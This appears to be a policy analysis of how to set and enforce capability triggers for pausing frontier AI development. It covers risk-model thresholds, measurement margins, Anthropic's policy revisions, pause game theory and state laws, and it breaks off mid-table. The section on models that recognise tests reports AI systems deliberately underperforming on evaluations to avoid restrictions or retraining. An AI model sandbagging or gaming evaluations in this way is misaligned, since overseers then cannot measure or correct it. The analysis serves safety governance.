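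The real estimates varied at least as much. Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts. On the ransomware attack, the human experts estimated much larger increases in loss than the simulated ones, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. For two of the other attacks, expected losses calculated from the simulated experts' estimates were lower with the AI of the time than without it. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the data for attacks without AI justified.

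The human estimates are also skewed. A few very large possible losses pulled the average above the 75th percentile, so a limit on average losses would trigger a pause at a lower score than the same limit on typical losses. A regulator therefore has to specify which kind of loss it is limiting.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2025, sensibly recommends that different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether an AI model has crossed such a limit. These risk models do not meet this standard yet, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They already help identify which steps hold attackers back and where experts disagree.

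Once a model can solve a benchmark's hardest task, further gains in capability no longer change its score, so the mapping can't support a trigger above that point.

SaferAI also intends the method for loss of control, the catastrophe that most pause proposals are meant to prevent, but the method is weakest there. Cybercrime is much easier to model because researchers have records of past attacks, though patchy ones, and can measure the harm in dollars. No AI has ever caused an irreversible loss of control, so every number in a model of it would rest on opinion.

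### Can anyone keep the promise?

A limit on tolerated risk is useful only if a developer can stay within it. Gan provides a test of whether a developer can do so and still reach every capability milestone within a set delay.

In Gan's scenario, the final model's state hazard without any safety research is about 57 times the industry-wide ceiling of 0.0492 a month. To stay under the ceiling, the developer needs safety knowledge of

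S = ln 57 ≈ 4.05.

If the developer puts all its compute into safety research, it gains at most 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months. The climb takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay is 12 months, so the developer has 30 months in total. Safety research could therefore be as little as 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, the developer can't keep both promises, whether it pauses early, pauses late or slows down throughout.

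Passing the test doesn't guarantee success, because a developer that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final model, and the test leaves out step hazard. At full speed, step hazard doubles the danger of the last step, which raises the knowledge required by ln 2, to 4.74. Gan's most safety-focused plan, which starts with a year of only safety research, works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Customers then lose 13 percent of the service's value over five years. If research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed, Gan's results don't show whether any plan works.

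The same arithmetic can produce a trigger level. The table uses the earlier capability-knowledge curve, with state hazard growing evenly from 0 to 1 on Gan's capability scale. Every entry is a best case because it assumes all chips are used for safety work.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Months needed to make the final model comply | Lowest monthly ceiling the final model could meet by month 30 | Highest capability that could meet both the 0.0492 ceiling and the deadline |
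|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| 0.57 | 30 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 0.082 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 69 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

A regulator that can't rule out a productivity of 0.25 should not promise this ceiling and this deadline for any model above 0.67. It could set the trigger no higher than 0.67, and allow development beyond that level only once it had evidence that safety research was more productive than that 0.25.

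All of this depends on the numbers used, and the main ones are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan set the ceiling at the level that uses up exactly the year of delay that the Project considers acceptable, not by judging how much risk is tolerable.

Using other people's risk estimates would change the answer a lot. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent, with the same ceiling and the same rate of learning, the final hazard would be only 4.4 times the ceiling. The developer would need about 6 months of safety research, and a productivity of 0.21 would pass the test.

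The ceiling is also much weaker than it looks. As the comparison of rules showed, a ceiling of 4.9 percent a month on its own limits the total chance of catastrophe only to 77 percent. To keep the total to 10 percent with a monthly ceiling alone, a regulator would have to set it at 0.35 percent, about a fourteenth of Gan's figure. The final model would then need 28 months of safety research, so even this best case would require a productivity of at least 0.95. Keeping the total to 1 percent would take 38 months, longer than the deadline allows. A cap on total hazard would be more flexible, because the developer could use more of its allowance in the dangerous final months.

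### Who should choose the inputs?

The three calculations mix facts, expert opinions and value judgments, and it matters which is which.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Measurement |
| Past attacks and losses | Measurement, with large gaps |
| Value of a year of life | Inference from how people trade money against small risks |
| How much a given score helps an attacker | Expert opinion |
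| Hazard at each capability level | Expert opinion or assumption |
| Productivity of safety research | Assumption |
| Affordable delay | Opinion about how far behind rivals are |
| Discount rate and weight of future generations | Choice |
| Tolerated risk | Choice |

The trigger level depends mostly on the hazard at each capability level and the tolerated risk. Developers routinely measure only one input, the benchmark score, and it matters least by itself. The hazard is an empirical question with little good evidence, and independent experts are the right people to estimate it. Expertise in AI gives nobody a special right to decide how much risk to tolerate, because that isn't a technical question.

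At present, companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but lets each company define and justify its own criteria for accepting them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limit, and the case for this is strong. The public bears most of the harm, and a company that sets its limit after seeing its own test results can easily persuade itself that the risk is acceptable. Regulators can also consult the public first, as the US nuclear regulator did in the early 1980s.

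Even a well-run consultation would have to settle conflicts of interest. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. In his go/no-go calculation with 3 percent discounting, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 76 percent, while someone with 70 years left should accept only up to 31 percent. Future generations have no vote, and neither do people in other countries, who would die in the same catastrophe. A national regulator is a better choice than a company, but its authority to accept a risk of extinction for the whole world is doubtful. This is a good reason to set the tolerated risk by international agreement, even if each country enforces it separately.

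Until then, a regulator can at least publish its calculation with the estimates and the choices listed separately. Independent assessors could update the hazard estimates as new evidence arrives, and the trigger would change accordingly. The tolerated risk should change only through the public process that set it, and preferably not while a developer is waiting for permission to continue.

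## How far should measurement error and delay lower the trigger?

The calculations above give a danger level, the capability at which development should already have stopped. A developer can only estimate capability from a test score, which may be wrong and is usually some weeks old, and it can't halt all its work on the day the score arrives. The trigger level therefore has to be far enough below the danger level that capability could not reach the danger level before the pause takes effect.

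### Four allowances

Suppose a model's score comes out just below the trigger, so work continues. The model may be more capable than its score, because scores contain random noise and because testers may miss some of what it can do. Capability then grows until the next test, which sets off the trigger, and keeps growing until the pause takes effect. The trigger T is low enough if the developer is still no higher than the danger level L at that point:

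T = L − [g × (τ + d) + e + z × σ]

Here g is the growth of capability per year, τ is the time between tests, d is the delay between a test and a working pause, and e is the capability that tests miss. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z depends on how sure the developer wants to be. For one-sided 95 percent confidence, z is 1.645.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the top score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent range of 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2. The table uses invented values for the danger level (190) and for missed capability (3 points).

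| Allowance | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between quarterly tests | 14 × 3/12 | 3.5 |
| Growth during a one-month response | 14 × 1/12 | 1.2 |
| Capability the tests miss | Assumed | 3.0 |
| Noise | 1.645 × 2 | 3.3 |
| Total | | 11.0 |

The trigger is therefore 179. At 14 points a year, each point of margin brings the pause forward by 26 days, and the whole margin brings it forward by about nine months. Better procedures can recover some of that time. Monthly tests, for example, raise the trigger to 181.4 and give the developer two more months.

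Slow tests, by contrast, require a larger margin. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before the results are. A six-month study would add 7 points to the margin. Public scores can also lag behind internal use. If a company uses a model in-house for three months before anyone scores it, the margin needs another 3.5 points.

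A margin safe enough for one company may be too small for an industry. If five companies each accept a 5 percent chance that noise exceeds the allowance, and their errors are independent, the chance that it happens to at least one is 23 percent. To bring that back to 5 percent, each company must be 99 percent confident that noise will stay within the allowance, which lowers the trigger to 177.7.

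### Is the index accurate enough near the trigger?

The noise allowance comes from a model that scored 162, and noise may be greater at 179. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope α, the model's expected score on that benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Models well above that level all score close to 100 percent, so the benchmark is little help in ranking them. The index is most precise where many benchmarks are about the right difficulty, and few are for the newest models. The 90 percent range for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is 3.2 points wide, and the range for Claude Fable 5 is twice as wide. If the standard deviation reached 4, the trigger would have to fall to 175.8.

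A very strong model might get no score, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10 and 90 percent. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, a model passes 90 percent once its capability is about 10.5 points above the difficulty. Unless someone builds enough harder benchmarks in time, a model at 190 could have fewer than four results in that range. A commitment should treat a missing score as crossing the trigger, or it would fail to cover the most capable models.

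Other tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks lasting at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

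Scores on the index also depend on how Epoch AI adjusts perfect benchmark results before it fits the formula, which it currently does by counting 100 percent as 99.9 percent (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The scale could change too, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and says in its *FAQ* that it may revisit these calibration points. A commitment that names a trigger of 179 should therefore also name the version of the index.

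A single average can hide strength in one area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model an overall score of 166, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 4-point gap between the mathematics and overall scores is larger than the allowance for missed capability. If the danger comes mainly from one skill, a separate trigger for that skill is safer than a larger margin on the average. The overall score was also unstable, as Epoch AI's figure for the same model had risen to 169 by November.

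### Faster growth and sudden jumps

The growth rate in the formula is a forecast, and past rates have not lasted. Epoch AI found that the top score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A margin based on the earlier trend would soon have been too small.

Growth may have doubled again in 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The index is consistent with this. Its top score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, or about 28 points a year. However, that rate compares only two models, and Epoch AI changed its scoring method in between.

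At 28 points a year, the two growth allowances come to 9.3 points instead of 4.7, and the trigger falls to 174, a score Claude Fable 5.2 has already reached. This isn't evidence that Anthropic should have stopped, because the danger level of 190 is invented. But a developer does need to revise the margin as the growth rate changes. More data may not settle that rate quickly. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

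The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in steps as models are released. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points, from 169 to 174. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record rose in twelve steps that averaged 2.2 points, but one of them, the release of OpenAI's o1, added 6. Both jumps are larger than the 4.7 points allowed for growth.

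Suppose a developer's model scores 178.9, just under the trigger. In the bad case the margin covers, its true capability is 6.3 points higher, or 185.2. A 5-point jump then takes the next model to 190.2, past the danger level before anyone has tested it. Part of the jump measured in November may have been noise. If both scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the true jump could be anywhere from about 0 to 10 points, so a developer can't safely treat 5 points as the largest possible jump.

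One solution is to apply the trigger to a forecast before training begins. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data. Some predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of capability, then use it to predict the score.

If a developer trains a model only when its forecast score is below the trigger, the trigger no longer needs allowances for growth, but it does need one for forecast error. Combining an invented forecast error of 3 points with the index's error of 2 gives a standard deviation of 3.6. The trigger is then 190 − 3 − 5.9, or about 181, which is slightly higher than before. This rule also stops the dangerous training run instead of discovering it afterwards. It still fails if the next jump is unlike anything in the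 data behind the forecast.

### Quickest detection

The margin depends only on the latest score, although earlier results may also contain useful evidence. Quickest detection is the mathematics of using the whole record to notice a change that happens at an unknown time. The observer sees only noisy signals and wants to raise the alarm soon after the change without raising too many false alarms. In Wald's sequential test, described earlier, the truth stays the same while the observer collects evidence, whereas here a developer may cross the line during testing.

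The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the standard version in the early 1960s. The best rule is to sound the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened reaches a fixed level. That level depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with each period of delay.

Let ρ be the chance that the developer crosses the line in a given month, if it has not done so already. After each monthly test, the odds that it has crossed become

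new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × strength of the new evidence.

Suppose ρ is 5 percent and the test is the one from the earlier example, in which a warning multiplies the odds by 4 and a clear result divides them by 4.

| Month | Test result | Probability that the developer has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 1% |
| 2 | Clear | 2% |
| 3 | Warning | 22% |
| 4 | Clear | 8% |
| 5 | Warning | 37% |
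| 6 | Warning | 73% |

If an unnecessary pause is as bad as spending one month past the line, the developer should pause when the probability reaches 11 percent, in month 3. If it is as bad as spending five months past the line, the developer should continue until the probability reaches 55 percent, in month 6.

When the danger is extreme, spending a month past the line is far worse than pausing unnecessarily, so the trigger should be low. But with a test this noisy, 79 percent of pauses under the 11 percent rule would be false alarms, and a company that has paused unnecessarily three times is unlikely to pause willingly a fourth time. A sensible compromise is a low trigger for a short halt and a better test, and a higher trigger for the full pause.

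Rules of this kind have become easier to write because Epoch AI can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, using a method Barry describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give a 72 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A commitment could similarly require a pause once the probability that a model is past a stated level reaches, say, 10 percent. The weak points are ρ and the accuracy of the test, because nobody knows either for AI.

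### Anthropic's early intervals and buffers

Anthropic's original 2023 policy included such a margin, stated in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to design its tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

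The safety margin covers the growth between tests, but only narrowly. If a model barely passes a test and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next one, a factor of 1.5 remains. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, the company would have about 2.2 months to test the model and stop before using up the remaining margin. If progress is twice as fast, it would have about 1.1 months.

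The whole sixfold buffer equals 9.8 months of normal growth. If a normal year adds 14 points to the Epoch index, 9.8 months add 11.4 points, which is very close to the margin calculated above. Anthropic's buffer was therefore about the right size for smooth growth, but it left little room for a surprise.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold step but lengthened the time interval to six months, partly so that testers would not have to rush. It also replaced the fixed buffer with a forecast of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. Doubling the interval adds 3.5 points of growth, but longer, more careful tests may miss less capability. The change was therefore a trade-off between two of the four allowances, and it was worthwhile only if the extra care uncovers at least 3.5 points of hidden capability.

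Anthropic's current policy has no fixed step in compute. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas than any it has already analysed. Those intervals are reasonable for a trigger, but Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, so there is no trigger level from which to subtract a margin.

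### Can compute replace a capability score?

A trigger based on training compute avoids most measurement error, because a developer can count the operations in a training run and knows the total in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators use compute because models had been gaining capability through ever larger training runs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US export framework used 10²⁶ as the threshold for its own legal requirements, but neither threshold triggers a pause.

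The EU's threshold would soon cover too many models to work well as a pause trigger. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Most of these will be well behind the frontier by then.

A fixed compute trigger also becomes looser every year. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training methods become three times as efficient. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The trigger would have to fall by two-thirds a year to guard the same capability level. Training compute also leaves out what a model gains from longer reasoning when in use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the shift toward such reasoning as a problem for laws built around the scale of pretraining.

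Pretraining loss, the measure behind Pachocki's "common limits", reflects improvements in pretraining methods, and Kaplan notes that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it misses gains from reinforcement learning, which can be very large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point gap is twice the entire margin calculated above. Pachocki's proposal would therefore have to rely heavily on its other measurements.

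Compute is more useful for checking that a pause is real, because a halt to capability research should free a great many chips.

### Models that recognise tests

The allowance for missed capability is the hardest to estimate, because the model can affect it. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported models whose written reasoning mentioned that a task was probably a test. In some experiments, models did worse on purpose when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining. Anthropic does not guarantee that it can keep meeting its standard on sabotage by misaligned AI, because models may increasingly have "the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

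Under the index formula, a little deliberate underperformance can hide more capability than the 3-point allowance covers. Suppose a model could solve 50 percent of a benchmark's tasks but deliberately fails one in five of those, so that it scores 40 percent. The formula would then understate its capability by 1.9 points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and by 5.1 points on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a shallower slope.

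Repeating a test averages out random noise, but it doesn't correct the score of a model that underperforms every time. Testers can reveal hidden capability by making the tests look more like ordinary work or by training the model on similar tasks first, but neither method puts an upper limit on how much is still hidden. A larger margin helps if the model underperforms slightly, but not if it can choose its score, because it could then stay under any trigger.

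### When the score decides whether work may continue

People can also distort a measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. AI companies now have good reason to get the highest benchmark scores they can, which helps to reveal what their models can do. A pause trigger reverses that incentive near the trigger level. Without lying outright, a company could then lower its reported scores by testing with worse prompts or weaker tools, allowing less time for each task, or submitting results only for benchmarks on which the model does badly.

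A company could also gain capability where the trigger doesn't measure it. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. With a limit on the Epoch index, a company could build a specialised model for AI research, which might be the most dangerous type of model to miss. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field.

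Rules on compute use face the same pressure. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that a definition must work even if companies relabel or adjust their research to avoid it. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research through. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) conclude that a basic audit of compute use would not withstand this pressure, but extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

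Letting any one of several tests start a pause makes evasion harder but false alarms more common. If three independent tests each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. If each also gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, at least one does so 27 percent of the time. The lower miss rate depends on the tests failing for different reasons. If a model recognises all three as tests, or the same company runs all three badly, the chance that all three miss a dangerous model could be close to 20 percent.

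Independent testing is the obvious remedy for a company's incentive to score low, but the public also needs to be able to check the testers' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The reason is sensible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check a close result. In the evaluators' calculation described earlier, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

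## Will the promise be kept when the trigger is reached?

Even a well-chosen trigger can fail, because the company has to decide again whether to pause once its model reaches the trigger, and by then it may have good reasons to continue. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, called time inconsistency, in 1977. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but not the best one to follow later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

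In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building a dam to letting them flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dam. A law against building on the flood plain would avoid the problem.

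A pause pledge can fail in the same way. Early on, it helps a company recruit careful researchers, reassure regulators and persuade competitors to make similar pledges. By the time the company reaches the trigger, it has already had most of these benefits, and pausing is mostly a sacrifice. The time-consistent speed limit described earlier doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the company obeys it.

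### When is pausing rational?

Suppose two developers have both reached the trigger, and each can pause or race ahead. The table gives invented values for one of them, and the other's are the same.

| Situation | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety is worth more than winning | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is worth more than shared safety | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
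| A second racer adds a lot of danger | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

If a second racer adds a lot of danger, a developer should pause whatever its rival does. In the other two situations, pausing alone is irrational, because racing is worth 1 and pausing alone is worth 0.

A promise to pause if the rival pauses is enough when shared safety is worth 3 and winning is worth 2, because neither developer then wants to break the deal as long as each can see that the other has stopped. If winning is worth 4, the promise isn't enough, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does.

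Detection can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a rival notices the cheating in time with probability q and starts racing too. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, which is less than 3 if q is above one third. A penalty can also work. A developer whose rival is racing will keep an unconditional promise only if it would lose more than 1 in fines, staff or trust by breaking it.

The developers may disagree about which situation they are in. A company that wants to continue has an obvious incentive to believe that its own model adds little to the danger.

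### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is the main real case. Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic also removed or weakened several more specific promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the governance researchers Williams and Freund, compares the old and new texts. The old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, and the new one covers only the next level. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but it no longer promises that, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, it will make a full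 case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

The old promise contained an exception from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It said it would then press the US government to act. So Anthropic might have been able to continue without breaking the letter of the old policy. Before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

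Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change.

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but its own doubts gave it a weak case for asking others to act.
- **Competitors.** This is the argument mentioned earlier, that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front.
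- **No regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models reached the higher thresholds. Instead, US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

The missing regulation mattered because one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

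Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and the competitor-dependent duties to delay described earlier. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at comparable cost, but it would not necessarily delay a model while doing so.

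The roadmap has had some results. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned research projects on extreme security. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its weapons safeguards, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another part of the October roadmap, a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. These projects are useful, but the company can complete all of them without stopping a training run.

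Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for updates between reports |
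| 3.4, July | Revised the AI research threshold again; gave at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, the fully unredacted reports |

None of these revisions restored the general duty to pause. Version 3.1 only confirms a freedom that every company already has.

### Was it ever a binding promise?

Critics in the AI safety community objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees said so. Others said people had chosen jobs partly because they believed the company would stop if its models became too dangerous. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression, despite the exception, and failed to correct it. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

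The policy's defenders reply that it was always open to revision. They say its main aims were to make the company work harder on safeguards and to provide a model for regulation, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a central goal. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from an implied unilateral pause. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to this change, but they came to see it more favourably because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

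The defenders are right about the text, but that doesn't fully answer the critics. If staff describe a policy as binding, the company gets the benefits of a binding promise even if its leadership can rewrite the policy.

It also matters how much of the change came from new information. The ambiguity of the tests was new information, and a sensible company should revise a policy when its tests turn out not to work. But the risk that competitors would continue was foreseeable, and Anthropic had written exceptions for some versions of it. Dropping the pledge for that reason is much closer to Kydland and Prescott's problem.

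### Did the trigger fail, or the unilateral promise?

Two of Anthropic's three reasons, competitors and missing regulation, apply to a company acting alone. A trigger that bound every frontier developer would largely remove both. The third reason, ambiguous thresholds, would remain and might become a bigger problem, because several companies would have reasons to dispute a result that stopped them all.

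Part of the original policy worked. Anthropic credits it with producing better filters against weapons advice and encouraging other companies to adopt similar policies. One company could build those safeguards at a reasonable cost, so the case suggests that a trigger can get a company to build safeguards when it is able to. It is much weaker evidence about whether a trigger can make a company stop, because Anthropic changed the rule before it had clearly reached a threshold that required a pause.

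Its voluntary delay in November 2026 wasn't much of a test either. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it, and the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors clearly didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. They might react differently to a pause with no end date while competitors went ahead.

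Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That is another unilateral promise, with a much vaguer trigger than the one the company dropped.

### Pausing together after a failed test

The most direct answer to the competitor problem is for several companies to stop at once. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme with five steps:

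1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a formal agreement between companies, a single auditor that tests all their models, or a legal requirement. In the payoff table, it replaces an unconditional promise with a conditional one. It also uses evidence sensibly, because a dangerous capability in one company's model is a sign that similar models may have it or soon will.

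The practical obstacles are considerable. Companies have to agree on what counts as failing, which work is "related", and how to check that the others have stopped. False alarms also become more disruptive, because one company's false alarm stops the whole group. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 41 percent chance of at least one unnecessary stop.

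The main legal obstacle is competition law. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be an illegal restraint of trade, even if their motives are good. A common auditor could reduce the need for competitors to share sensitive information, but they would still be agreeing to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei made coordination between companies in democratic countries the second step of his three-step plan, and acknowledged that some useful forms of it would need government support. A government could remove this obstacle by exempting such agreements from competition law, or make them unnecessary by legally requiring companies to pause.

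### Do SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce a pause?

Neither law requires a developer to pause when a model reaches a particular capability level.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A company that published a pause trigger in this framework and then ignored it could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't require the company to keep the trigger, because it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework, so the law may not cover a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

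New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is negligible for a leading AI company.

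Such laws would be much better at holding companies to their promises with one fairly small change, a delay of six or twelve months before any weakening of a framework takes effect. A company then couldn't drop its trigger just as it reached it. It could still correct a badly designed test, but it would have to do so well in advance or convince a regulator that the change was urgent.

### What embedded evaluators can do

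Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as its employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. By the end of November, the evaluators included METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, under the terms it announced in October.

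Evaluators make cheating easier to detect and a broken promise more embarrassing. They would also help with conditional promises, because each company would have better evidence that its rivals had stopped. But comparing them to bank supervisors overstates their power. A bank supervisor works for an authority that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. It also can't report a broken promise to pause if the company has already dropped that promise. Evaluators are therefore necessary for enforcement, but a government would have to provide the power to stop a company.

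### "Agreements Have a Clock"

A government that binds its own companies still has to worry about foreign ones, and no court can hold countries to an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

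The two countries can agree to pause, but either might secretly continue. Gan uses these values for each country:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, both countries race, because each does better by advancing whatever the other does. With inspections, a country that discovers the other's secret project can restart its own, which leaves both with a payoff of 1.0. The incentive to cheat disappears if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of discovering the project in time.

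Inspectors have to find a secret project before the follower catches up, and that gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a project that starts later runs faster. More inspections can make up for the shorter time, but they reduce the agreement's benefits.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
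|---|---|---|
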